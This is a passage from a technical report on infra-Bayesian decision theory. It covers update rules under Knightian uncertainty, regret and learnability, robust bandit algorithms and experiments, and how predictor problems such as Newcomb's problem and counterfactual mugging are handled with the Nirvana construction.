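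This is a good argument when somebody designs the system in advance, because the designer wants the guarantee of 2/3 and loses it if the system reconsiders halfway. It is weaker for an agent that cares only about what happens from now on and never endorsed a plan. Even a Bayesian with a single distribution faces the same dispute in counterfactual mugging, where the agent must pay in one branch for a reward it could have received only in another.

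### Other ways out

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) still had the agent condition each distribution separately, but they restricted the sets of distributions it may start with. If one distribution's probability for an observation is combined with another's probabilities after that observation, the result must also be in the set. An agent that starts with such a set never departs from its plan when it updates this way.

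The urn's credal set does not meet the condition. Its members give "not yellow" a probability between 1/3 and 1, and they give red a probability between 1/3 and 1 after that observation. Meeting the condition requires adding every combination of these probabilities, which lets the initial probability of red range from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. With this larger set, the agent prefers red whether yellow pays 0 or 1. It keeps to its plan, but that plan differs from the original and depends on possibilities the agent can rule out. The restriction changes nothing if an adversary really can choose afresh after each observation, because the set then contains all the combinations from the start.

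Marciano Siniscalchi's approach allows preferences to change. The agent foresees what it will want later and chooses the best plan that it will carry out. In the urn example, it knows that it will bet on red after "not yellow", so it values the situation at 1/3 and would pay to bind itself to black. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) argued that an agent with Ellsberg's preferences must either refuse free information or let payoffs it can no longer get influence its choices, and that this counts against calling the preferences rational. Siniscalchi's agent can refuse free information, while the infra-Bayesian agent lets payoffs it can no longer get influence its choices.

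Hanany and Klibanoff's own remedy is closer to the infra-Bayesian one. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, theirs takes account of payoffs outside the event, but it updates to a credal set and keeps to its plan by conditioning only some of its distributions. When yellow pays 1 in the 90-ball urn, their most cautious rule conditions only the distributions that make black at least as likely as red. A bet on black is then worth 1/2 and a bet on red 1/3, so the agent keeps its plan to bet on black. Which distributions the agent conditions can depend on the available options as well as on the payoffs. In their 120-ball urn, if a third option that pays 19/36 on either red or black is added, no single updated set supports the plan both when yellow pays 0 and when it pays 1.

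Hanany and Klibanoff's rule guarantees only that the option that was best when the agent planned is still best after it updates. They prove that no rule that always returns a set of probabilities can preserve the agent's whole ranking of the options on L. The infra-Bayesian rule does preserve it, which is possible because its result need not be a set of probabilities, as the case where yellow pays 1/2 shows. An agent may not need to preserve the whole ranking, though. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that the usual arguments for consistency concern only the option the agent chose, since an agent can reorder the options it rejected and still keep to its plan.

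More recent proposals make different trade-offs. In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) keep the principle that only payoffs on the observed event count, and let the agent work backwards from the end of the problem. But their agent may care about when it learns something, even if the news changes none of its options. In Hill's *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019), the agent keeps the conditional beliefs in which it is most confident and gives up the others. Separate conditioning and maximum likelihood are special cases of this rule.

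The infra-Bayesian update rule is the natural choice for an agent that must keep a guarantee stated in advance, because it reproduces the original ranking exactly. The rule may still matter less in practice than in theory, since an agent that computes its whole policy at the start can follow that policy without updating any belief. Kosoy has written that good learning algorithms now seem more important to her than a good update rule. She also suspects that an agent would lose little by using a cruder rule that remembers only the current state, in processes where it can always get from any state to any other.

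## Why act on the worst case, and can such an agent learn?

Keeping to a plan is of little use if the plan is too cautious. Readers of the 2020 posts objected that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average case. For example, a person could have a stroke within the next few seconds, but people don't usually plan their day around that possibility.

### Which worst case?

Murphy chooses a distribution, not an outcome, so an agent that knows a coin is fair values a ticket that pays 1 on heads at 0.5, even though the worst outcome is 0. Under each law, Murphy can choose only distributions that the law allows. If a law caps the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, an agent that has learned this law assumes a risk no higher than that cap when it plans.

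A law under which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choices. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.05 to a law under which every policy has value 0. The overall value of each policy is then 0.95 times its value under the remaining laws, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Disasters in which some actions still matter are harder to handle. In an example with made-up numbers, a day's work is worth 1 under the ordinary law, and a day of saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.9. Under the meteor law, work is worth 0 and goodbyes are worth 0.1. If the meteor law has weight w, work is worth 1 − w and goodbyes are worth 0.9 − 0.8w, so the agent works unless w is above 1/2. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about which law holds, it compares the worst cases, which are 0 for work and 0.1 for goodbyes, and spends the day on goodbyes. When a reader raised this point,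 Appel accepted it and answered that an agent would normally put the meteor in the prior, where a low weight keeps it from mattering much.

So the objection succeeds against an agent that puts all its uncertainty into one set. Kosoy's informal rule is to assume the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. The theory does not specify which uncertainties those are, and a designer's mistake about them can have serious consequences.

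### Is it risk aversion under another name?

An agent that is risk-averse in the usual sense prefers a sure 50 cents to a fair coin flip for a dollar, because it values the second 50 cents less than the first. An infra-Bayesian agent whose utility is linear in money is indifferent between the two, because it is cautious only where it does not know the probabilities.

One critic of the 2020 posts wanted beliefs to reflect the facts and caution to be a separate matter of taste. Suppose another agent produces the odd-numbered bits in a sequence, and we suspect they are 1 slightly more often than 0. A risk-averse person might place a small bet on 1, whereas an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would place none. Kosoy replied that under a credal set, with utility linear in money, the best stake on a single bet is always everything or nothing, but more general beliefs can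 make an intermediate stake best. In her example, the belief comes from two a-measures with b = 0, one with weight 3 on outcome 0 and the other with weight 1 on outcome 1. If the agent has 50 cents and bets x dollars on outcome 1 at even odds, the bet is worth the smaller of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x. The best stake is 25 cents, which is worth 0.75.

That shows the formalism can express partial caution, but not where such a belief would come from. Kosoy interprets a more general belief as a guarantee whose level varies with the true distribution, whereas a credal set is simply right or wrong about that distribution. So the critic is partly right, because an agent's bets alone may not reveal whether it is ignorant or merely cautious.

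Kosoy defends the minimum mainly because she wants an agent that provably obtains at least a certain utility whenever one of its hypotheses is true. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. This defence does not depend on attitudes to risk.

### Regret and learnability

An agent that knows which law is true can secure that law's guarantee at once. Other agents have to learn, and regret is what the learning costs them. Write E_Λ(π) for the lowest expected utility of policy π over the belief Λ(π). The regret of π under the law Λ is

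Reg(π, Λ) = max over π′ of E_Λ(π′) − E_Λ(π).

The size of the regret depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Learning theorists multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1, and rescale the total to stay between 0 and 1. A set of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 under every law in the set as γ approaches 1. Fifty steps of trial and error add a lot of regret for an agent with γ = 0.99, which cares mostly about the next few hundred steps, but hardly any for an agent with γ = 0.9999.

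By definition, if the true environment is among those that Λ allows, the agent's expected utility is at least Λ's best worst-case value minus the regret. A patient agent is therefore guaranteed nearly that best worst-case value, without having been told that Λ is true.

Several laws can be true at once, which further weakens the charge of pessimism. Suppose the agent bets every round on the earlier coin, whose probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45. A law that allows any probability is true but guarantees nothing for either ticket. A law that allows only probabilities in that interval is also true, and it guarantees 0.55 per round for the tails ticket. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret under every law on its list earns at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees.

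Given a prior over laws, we can average the regrets by weighting each law's regret by its prior weight. The policy with the highest value under the mixed belief also has the lowest average regret. If a countable set of laws is learnable and each has positive weight, this policy learns all of them. This is because the regret under a law of weight w is at most the average regret divided by w. For example, if the average regret is 0.001, the regret under a law of weight 0.05 is at most 0.02.

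How much an agent can learn depends on what Murphy may change. If Murphy chooses the bias of a coin once, an agent that bets according to past frequencies soon does well. If Murphy may choose a new bias before every flip, the agent can't use past flips to predict the next one, and no strategy helps. Regret can be zero in the second case, but only because the best payoff that any strategy can guarantee under that law is so low.

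### Traps

Some sets of laws are not learnable at all. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with two environments and a single fateful move. In one environment, a certain first move leads to Heaven, where the loss is minimal for ever, and any other leads to Hell, where it is maximal. In the other environment, the moves are swapped. Whatever the agent does first, its regret in one of the environments is as large as it can be, and patience doesn't help because there is no second attempt. (Choosing at random still leaves a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them.)

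An action with irreversible consequences of this sort is called a trap. The real world has many traps, most obviously actions that lead to death. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do about traps, and infra-Bayesianism does not try to give one. An agent facing traps can still follow the best policy under its prior, but it may do much worse than it could guarantee if it knew the true law.

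Learning theorists therefore assume that the environment has no traps. They commonly require that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The weaker condition that the agent can force a return to the starting state also suffices.

### Bandits with an adversary

The first detailed regret bounds concern bandit problems, named after slot machines. On each round, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. Nothing carries over to the next round except what the agent has learned, so there are no traps.

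For ordinary bandits with K arms, the standard algorithm is upper confidence bound (UCB). It adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has pulled that arm, then pulls the arm with the highest total. Either that arm is good, or pulling it helps the agent correct an estimate that was too high. Over T rounds, the regret is at most about √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can improve on √(KT) by more than a constant factor. The regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

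In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gave every arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. The agent knows only a class of hypotheses about these sets. On each round it picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Kosoy measured regret against the value of this zero-sum game, which is the most the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. Her algorithm, IUCB, builds on UCB. For a class of problems that includes ordinary linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of an arm's features, IUCB's regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

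### From bandits to reinforcement learning

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory, under the name "robust", to problems in which the agent may observe much more than its reward. A law assigns a credal set of observations to each action, and nature may choose differently from that set on every round, based on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the robot has only a set of possibilities for the people in the house, who may react to what it did yesterday.

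This also covers episodic reinforcement learning, where an "action" is a whole policy for one episode and an "observation" is everything that happens during it.

Their algorithm separates prediction from choice. On each round, an estimator predicts what each action would bring. The algorithm then draws an action from a distribution chosen so that, for every law on the list, either the agent loses little if that law is true or the observation is likely to tell against the current estimate. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well this can be done. Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced it for ordinary hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy define a "fuzzy" version,

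min over p, max over μ of E[V(M) − f(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p is a distribution over actions a, and μ spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the laws M. V(M) is the best guarantee under M, f(a) is the predicted reward of a under the estimate M̄, and D is a distance. If a law is at twice the permitted squared distance from the estimate, μ can still give it weight 1/2.

The distance is not symmetric. From a set Ψ to a set Φ, it is the farthest that any member of Ψ lies from its nearest member of Φ. If we measure distance by the probability of heads, the distance from the interval 0.3–0.45 to the interval 0–1 is zero, while the distance the other way is 0.55. The first distance is zero because a coin from the narrow interval is always consistent with the wide one.

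The estimator works like a prediction market, as in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting paper. It must also avoid overestimating rewards. For ordinary hypotheses, this follows from accuracy, but here this property needs a separate bound.

For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶ (this report's calculation, not the paper's). With episodes of length 10, that threshold is 20 episodes for 10 states and 2 actions, but a billion for 100 states and 10 actions. For linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy kept the √T and reduced the dependence on the hypothesis class's dimension from quadratic to linear.

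They also proved a lower bound on regret. According to the announcement, *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, the upper and lower bounds are not quite as close together as in the classical theory, but they are close enough to determine which classes of laws allow regret that grows like T raised to some power below 1. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret in the reinforcement learning setting is an open question.

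### Can a computer run it?

This matters because the whole case against Bayesian agents began with what an agent can afford to compute. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case with a fast algorithm. The arms x form a ball, as do the outcomes y, and the reward is linear in both. A law is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the mean outcome. For instance, it might fix the sum of two coordinates of the mean and leave the adversary free to divide that sum between them. (A technical condition keeps the solutions of the equations from merely grazing the ball of outcomes.)

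Their simpler algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid of arm–outcome pairs that it treats as possible, which starts small and is enlarged whenever a block's average falls outside it. If some arm has no outcome in the ellipsoid, the algorithm tries that arm. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. This combines optimism about the law with pessimism about the adversary, because a small ellipsoid leaves Murphy few options.

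Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n of them can happen. A block that leads to an enlargement may add up to n to the regret. Every other block adds about √n, and there are at most about T/n such blocks. The total is about n log n + T/√n, which is lowest near n = T^(2/3), where the regret is about T^(2/3). A second algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and a regret of about √T is already unavoidable for them.

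The algorithm never has to identify the law completely. If the adversary makes only some of the choices the law allows, the agent does not need to discover the others.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of probability distributions over finitely many results) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy for an agent that knows the law, but learning is still hard. They disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and that AI models drafted the appendix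 proofs from their notes.

### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent that stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures. As a check, they ran it with a single a-measure on four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

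In their second test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may reset both probabilities before each round. No matter how well arm 1 has been paying, the agent pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one pair of extreme values for the two probabilities, so some preferred arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

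In the third test, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays more often. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of paying −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesians assign a probability to it. "Greedy" agents take the action with the highest current value. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

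| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
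| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent far outperforms a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but only ties with a greedy Bayesian whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. If, as the regrets suggest, each run had 100 rounds and each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, then in the median safe run the infra-Bayesian agent would have pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and gathered almost no evidence about whether the better arm was safe.

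The meteor problem recurs here because the experimenters put "safe or risky" into the set rather than the prior, and a remote danger in the set counts in full. This protects the agent if nobody can estimate the danger, but wastes most of the available reward if somebody can.

These tests are too limited to support the paper's title. They cover only bandits and a simple prediction problem, with no states, few outcomes and small lists of hypotheses. The paper also acknowledges that regret still grows linearly with time. This is consistent with the √T theorems, because the tests compare the agent with one that knows the true world, while the theorems compare it with what the law guarantees. If arm 1 in the second test really pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 every round by the first standard and nothing by the second.

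### Would another rule do?

Kosoy has also looked to learnability for a reason to prefer the minimum. She considers rules that assign a number to each credal set over short stretches of experience. Each stretch consists of the k steps after a random moment in the agent's future, with later moments less likely to be picked. The agent's policy determines a credal set over what happens in those steps, and the agent chooses the policy whose set gets the highest number. Under the worst-case rule, the number is the lowest expected reward in the set. A class of laws is learnable under a given rule if a sufficiently patient agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest number possible under each law.

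She finds that an agent using the worst-case rule can learn a broad class of finite-state laws in which it can always get from any state to any other. The same holds for a weighted average of the worst and best cases, which she calls mesomism and economists call the Hurwicz criterion. Rules that never give a larger set a lower number also seem learnable to her, but she considers them uninteresting because they in effect assume that nature cooperates with the agent. Many natural-looking rules are not learnable in general, such as adding the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another.

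She leaves open whether any other continuous rules are learnable. If none are, that would be a new kind of argument for the worst-case rule, since as far as she knows nobody has used learnability as an axiom of decision theory. She believes all or most of these claims but has not written out all the proofs in detail.

Even a favourable answer would not single out the worst-case rule, because it would not rule out mesomism. Ruling out mesomism requires the guarantee, which fails once the best case has any weight, because the number the agent maximises can then be higher than what it receives in a true environment that the law allows. Kosoy has mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, almost any guarantee one might want from a policy can be expressed as a worst case over a suitable infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Minimising the largest possible regret, a popular alternative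 rule, also reduces to the worst-case rule if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. If these results hold up, the worst-case rule is less restrictive than it looks, and most of the disagreement becomes about which guarantees an agent should have.

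## What does the agent do when its choices are predicted?

An agent may also need a guarantee that holds against someone who can predict its actions. On AXRP, Kosoy calls this situation a special case of the realizability problem, because an agent cannot fully model whoever predicts it.

### A box filled in advance

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. In Kosoy's version, Omega, a predictor that is always correct, offers the agent two boxes. The agent may take the first box alone or both. The second box holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

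Agents that take one box therefore leave with $1,000,000, and those that take both leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, still recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, and recommends taking one box.

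The environments defined so far can respond only to the agent's past actions. Omega fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent acts, so an ordinary environment can specify only that the box is full or empty. Suppose the agent's set contains both of these environments, and its utility is linear in dollars. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 or $0, and taking both yields $1,001,000 or $1,000. The worst cases are $0 and $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

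### Murphy makes the prediction

Diffractor and Kosoy represent a predictor, Omega, as a set of ordinary environments. For each policy that Omega might predict, they construct an environment in which Omega acts on that prediction, whatever the agent does. Murphy picks the environment, so in effect Murphy makes the prediction. They then add a rule to every environment that ends the history in Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with a very high reward (infinite in the 2020 posts), if the agent's action differs from the predicted one. An ordinary environment can include this rule because it applies only after the agent has acted.

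| The agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Murphy minimises the agent's expected utility, so it predicts correctly to avoid Nirvana, where utility is infinite. The agent's worst-case utility is then 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. Murphy can also randomise between the predictions, but any chance of a false one makes the expected utility infinite.

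The agent never reaches Nirvana and does not plan to. Diffractor and Kosoy require that Murphy can avoid Nirvana whatever the agent's policy is. Without that condition, the agent might ignore everything else to pursue an infinite reward.

### Paying for a coin that fell the other way

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950, while one that refuses expects $0.

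The same construction works here. In the table, N is the value of Nirvana, which the agent can reach only if the coin lands heads.

| On heads, the agent | Omega predicts "pays" | Omega predicts "refuses" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays | 499,950 | N/2 |
| Refuses | N/2 + 500,000 | 0 |

With an infinite N, Murphy predicts correctly. Paying is worth 499,950 and refusing 0, so the agent plans to pay.

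Once the coin has landed heads, an agent following causal or evidential decision theory compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. It would have promised beforehand to pay, but would need some outside means of binding itself to that promise. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need one, because its update keeps the expected payoff from the tails branch as a constant. This constant is 500,000 in the environment where Omega predicts payment and 0 in the environment where Omega predicts refusal. If the agent refuses, Murphy can pick the second environment, where the agent gets 0. If the agent pays, the second environment leads to Nirvana, so Murphy picks the first, where paying is worth 499,950 as evaluated before the coin flip.

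### What a law may depend on

Diffractor and Kosoy distinguish three kinds of law by how the results may depend on the policy.

A law is *causal* if it comes from a set of ordinary environments, so that the policy matters only through the actions the agent takes. These environments may include Nirvana.

A law without Nirvana is *pseudocausal* if two policies that differ only in situations that never arise cannot have different results. More precisely, suppose a distribution over histories belongs to Λ(π), the law's belief about policy π. If another policy π′ could also have produced every history to which the distribution gives positive probability, then the distribution must also belong to Λ(π′).

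An *acausal* law need not meet either condition, so the results may depend on the policy in almost any way.

Counterfactual mugging is not causal, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, which cannot happen in an ordinary environment. It is still pseudocausal, because if Omega predicts a refusal, the history in which the agent refuses on heads has probability one half, and an agent that pays could not produce that history.

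Newcomb's original problem is an easier test than it seems. The agent sees the money only after choosing, so its histories would be the same in an ordinary environment that paid $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. A classical reinforcement learner fails in other games with predictors, but Kosoy points out that it learns to take one box if it plays this game repeatedly.

The translation from a pseudocausal law to a causal one starts with the distributions that the law allows for each policy. The agent then plays its actual policy, and Nirvana follows as soon as its action departs from the history it was supposed to produce. Diffractor and Kosoy proved that this gives a causal law, and that removing every distribution in which Nirvana has positive probability recovers the original law. One can therefore work either with ordinary environments and Nirvana or with policy-dependent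 laws without Nirvana.

### When a false prediction never comes to light

The translation fails for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Here Omega fills the first box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. The agent sees the contents before choosing, so its policy has two parts. (The stakes below are the same as before, while Diffractor and Kosoy's example uses $1 and $100.)

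| If full, takes | If empty, takes | Omega predicts "one if full", fills box | Omega predicts "both if full", leaves it empty | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One | Both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | One | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Both | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that would take only one box if it saw that box was full should get $1,000,000. But if Murphy predicts that the agent would take both, the box is empty, so the agent never sees it full and can't show that the prediction was wrong. Two policies tie at $1,000, and one of them is to take both boxes whatever the agent sees.

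The law for this problem is acausal. For an agent that always takes both boxes, it allows only the history "empty, takes both". An agent that takes both only when the box is empty could also produce that history, but the law allows that agent only the history "full, takes one".

A perfect predictor does not always cause this trouble. Suppose Omega fills the box if it predicts that the agent would take only one box on seeing it *empty*, and the agent would in fact do so. If Murphy leaves the box empty, the agent takes only that box, giving up the $1,000, which proves the prediction false and sends the agent to Nirvana. Murphy therefore has to fill the box, and the agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Diffractor and Kosoy explain that the agent can accept a loss in a bad situation to make that situation impossible. Difficulties arise when it has to accept a loss in a good situation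 to make that situation possible, because a false prediction may keep it from ever getting there.

### How good must Nirvana be?

If Nirvana is infinitely good, a small chance of error by Omega solves the problem with transparent boxes. Suppose Omega does the opposite of what its prediction requires in 1% of cases. If Murphy falsely predicts "both if full", the box is still full 1% of the time, and the agent then reaches Nirvana by taking one box. Even a 1% chance of Nirvana has infinite expected value, so Murphy has to predict correctly. The policy "one if full, both if empty" is therefore worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010, while taking both boxes in either case is worth only 11,000.

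A finite Nirvana may be too small. Under the false prediction, the better policy is worth 0.01N + 990. If N is 1,001,000, the largest payoff in the game, that is 11,000 and the two policies tie again. With any higher N, the agent chooses the right policy, but Murphy keeps mispredicting until N reaches about 98.9 million. Until then, the agent undervalues the game and might accept too small a payment to stay out of it.

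In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, a Nirvana reward N equal to the largest payoff, 1,000,000, is just enough to make Murphy predict correctly. A paying agent gets 500,000 if the prediction is false, 50 more than if it is correct. If heads came up only 1% of the time, N would have to be about 99 million.

In a repeated game, Nirvana can give the agent the maximum reward of 1 in every later round. This is often enough for a patient agent. If each false prediction has a 1% chance of being exposed, Murphy can make about 100 of them on average before the agent enters Nirvana for good. With γ = 0.9999, the agent loses at most about 1% of its total reward in those rounds. Diffractor and Kosoy found this finite version mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory. It does not work if the situation that would expose a false prediction is extremely unlikely or too far in the future.

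### How closely the theory matches updateless decision theory

In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, taking into account the policy's effect on predictors. The overview of the 2020 posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*, states that the theory "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT". Diffractor and Kosoy proved a precise version of this claim for agents that may use acausal laws. Given a set of environments that depend on the policy, such an agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. If the set contains only one environment, this is ordinary UDT. An agent that starts with the acausal law for transparent boxes therefore gets the $1,000,000.

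The theorem requires that changes to the agent's policy for the distant future have little effect now. It covers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It would not apply if Omega required this in every future round, because a policy change for a round arbitrarily far away could then determine what is in the box today.

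The proof also assumes that the agent already has the right law. For an agent that has to learn, Kosoy considers pseudocausality a reasonable limit. Updateless decision theory requires an agent to follow its original policy even after an observation that its hypothesis rules out, but a learner has to give up the hypothesis at that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that decision problems must be fair, using the example of a problem that rewards only agents that choose in alphabetical order. Kosoy compares the excluded problems to this one. A critic replied that a learning agent should still manage to solve transparent boxes. Kosoy suspects that this can be proved impossible, but she has not proved it.

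The comparison with the alphabetical problem is not entirely convincing, because that problem rewards a particular way of making decisions, while Omega responds only to what the agent would do with a full box. The argument from learning is better, and the loss is smaller than it looks because real predictors make mistakes. But if Omega errs only once in a billion rounds, an agent may have to be extremely patient to benefit.

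The limit is different in Kosoy's later physicalist version, whose hypotheses describe physics and computations together. She expects that agent to take one box in a repeated version of the transparent problem, but to depart from updateless decision theory elsewhere. Suppose the agent presses button A or B and then faces Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent takes one box. The physicalist agent might take both boxes, because it may not regard an agent that pressed the other button as itself, and so may treat that agent's choice as unpredictable.

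Diffractor and Kosoy also left out the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver has to choose at a motorway exit without remembering whether he has already passed one. Their agents always remember their whole history.

### Is Nirvana only a trick?

One critic asked why anyone should add impossible cases with an infinite reward just so that Murphy will ignore them, when one could simply cross them out. The answer to Newcomb's problem then seems to come from the person who set up the table. Another reader noted that an evidential decision theorist who gives false predictions zero probability would also take one box. That is true, but the two approaches disagree on counterfactual mugging.

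A similar device can work with other decision rules. Kosoy agreed that an agent planning for the best case would take one box if a false prediction carried an infinitely *bad* reward. But adding Nirvana does not ensure that a Bayesian takes one box. Suppose Nirvana is worth 100 million and a Bayesian thinks it 90% likely that Omega predicted one box. Taking both boxes is then worth about 90 million and taking one is worth 10.9 million, so the Bayesian takes both, hoping to prove Omega wrong.

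Appel later showed that Nirvana need not be added separately if the agent's belief covers whole histories, including its own action, and the agent evaluates each action by updating on it. In Newcomb's problem, the belief contains two histories, "full, takes one" and "empty, takes both". Updating on "takes one" leaves the first unchanged and contradicts the second. The update rule needs a payoff for the contradicted history. If that payoff were 0, Murphy would always pick the contradiction and every action would be worth 0, so the rule assigns the highest possible payoff and Murphy never picks it, which is the Nirvana construction. In the newer notation, the contradicted history loses its weight, and missing weight already counts as a payoff of 1.

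So Nirvana crosses cases out, as the critic suggested, but it also works when only part of a distribution contradicts the action. This can make the agent choose an action merely because it was unlikely to. Suppose going left is worth 0.4 and going right 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's choice and reduce its utility to 0. If the agent's only distribution gives 99.9% to going left and 0.1% to going right because of a cosmic ray, the update values left at 0.4006 and right at 0.999, so the agent goes right. It would choose a disastrous action for the same reason.

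Appel fixes this by leaving the agent's own action open. The belief has one distribution for each intention, with a 0.1% chance that a cosmic ray flips the intended action, so left is worth 0.4006 and right 0.5005. The agent still goes right, but now because going right is better. The result depends on writing down the right belief. Diffractor and Kosoy acknowledged that their analysis of these puzzles "is cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already has the right belief.

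Kosoy mainly answers that the critics look at single problems, where one can always put the desired answer in by hand, while she cares about what an agent can learn. According to her, a classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games with a predictor, but an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. This describes what an ideal agent would achieve and gives no efficient algorithm. It is still a stronger reason to take the theory seriously than its one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which evidential decision theory also recommends.

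### The best provable reward

Kosoy has also restated the worst-case rule for a single choice without mentioning a worst case. She adds an imaginary Omega that predicts the action, leaves its prediction completely open, and assigns the highest possible reward whenever the prediction is false. She then scores each action by how high a reward follows from the agent's belief together with the statement that Omega predicts that action. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

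For the coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, "Omega predicts the heads ticket" implies an expected reward of at least 0.3 if Omega is right, and "Omega predicts the tails ticket" implies at least 0.55. The agent therefore takes the tails ticket, as before. For credal sets, "implies" means exactly that one set contains the other. Kosoy identifies this way of choosing with the rule of modal updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal in which an agent takes the action for which it can prove the best result. She has checked the equivalence only for credal sets but expects it to hold for more general beliefs.

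## Why does copying an agent upset ordinary prediction?

The predictor problems always involved one agent with one next observation. Copying the agent breaks this assumption, which makes prediction difficult even before the agent has a decision to make.

### A trick for winning the lottery

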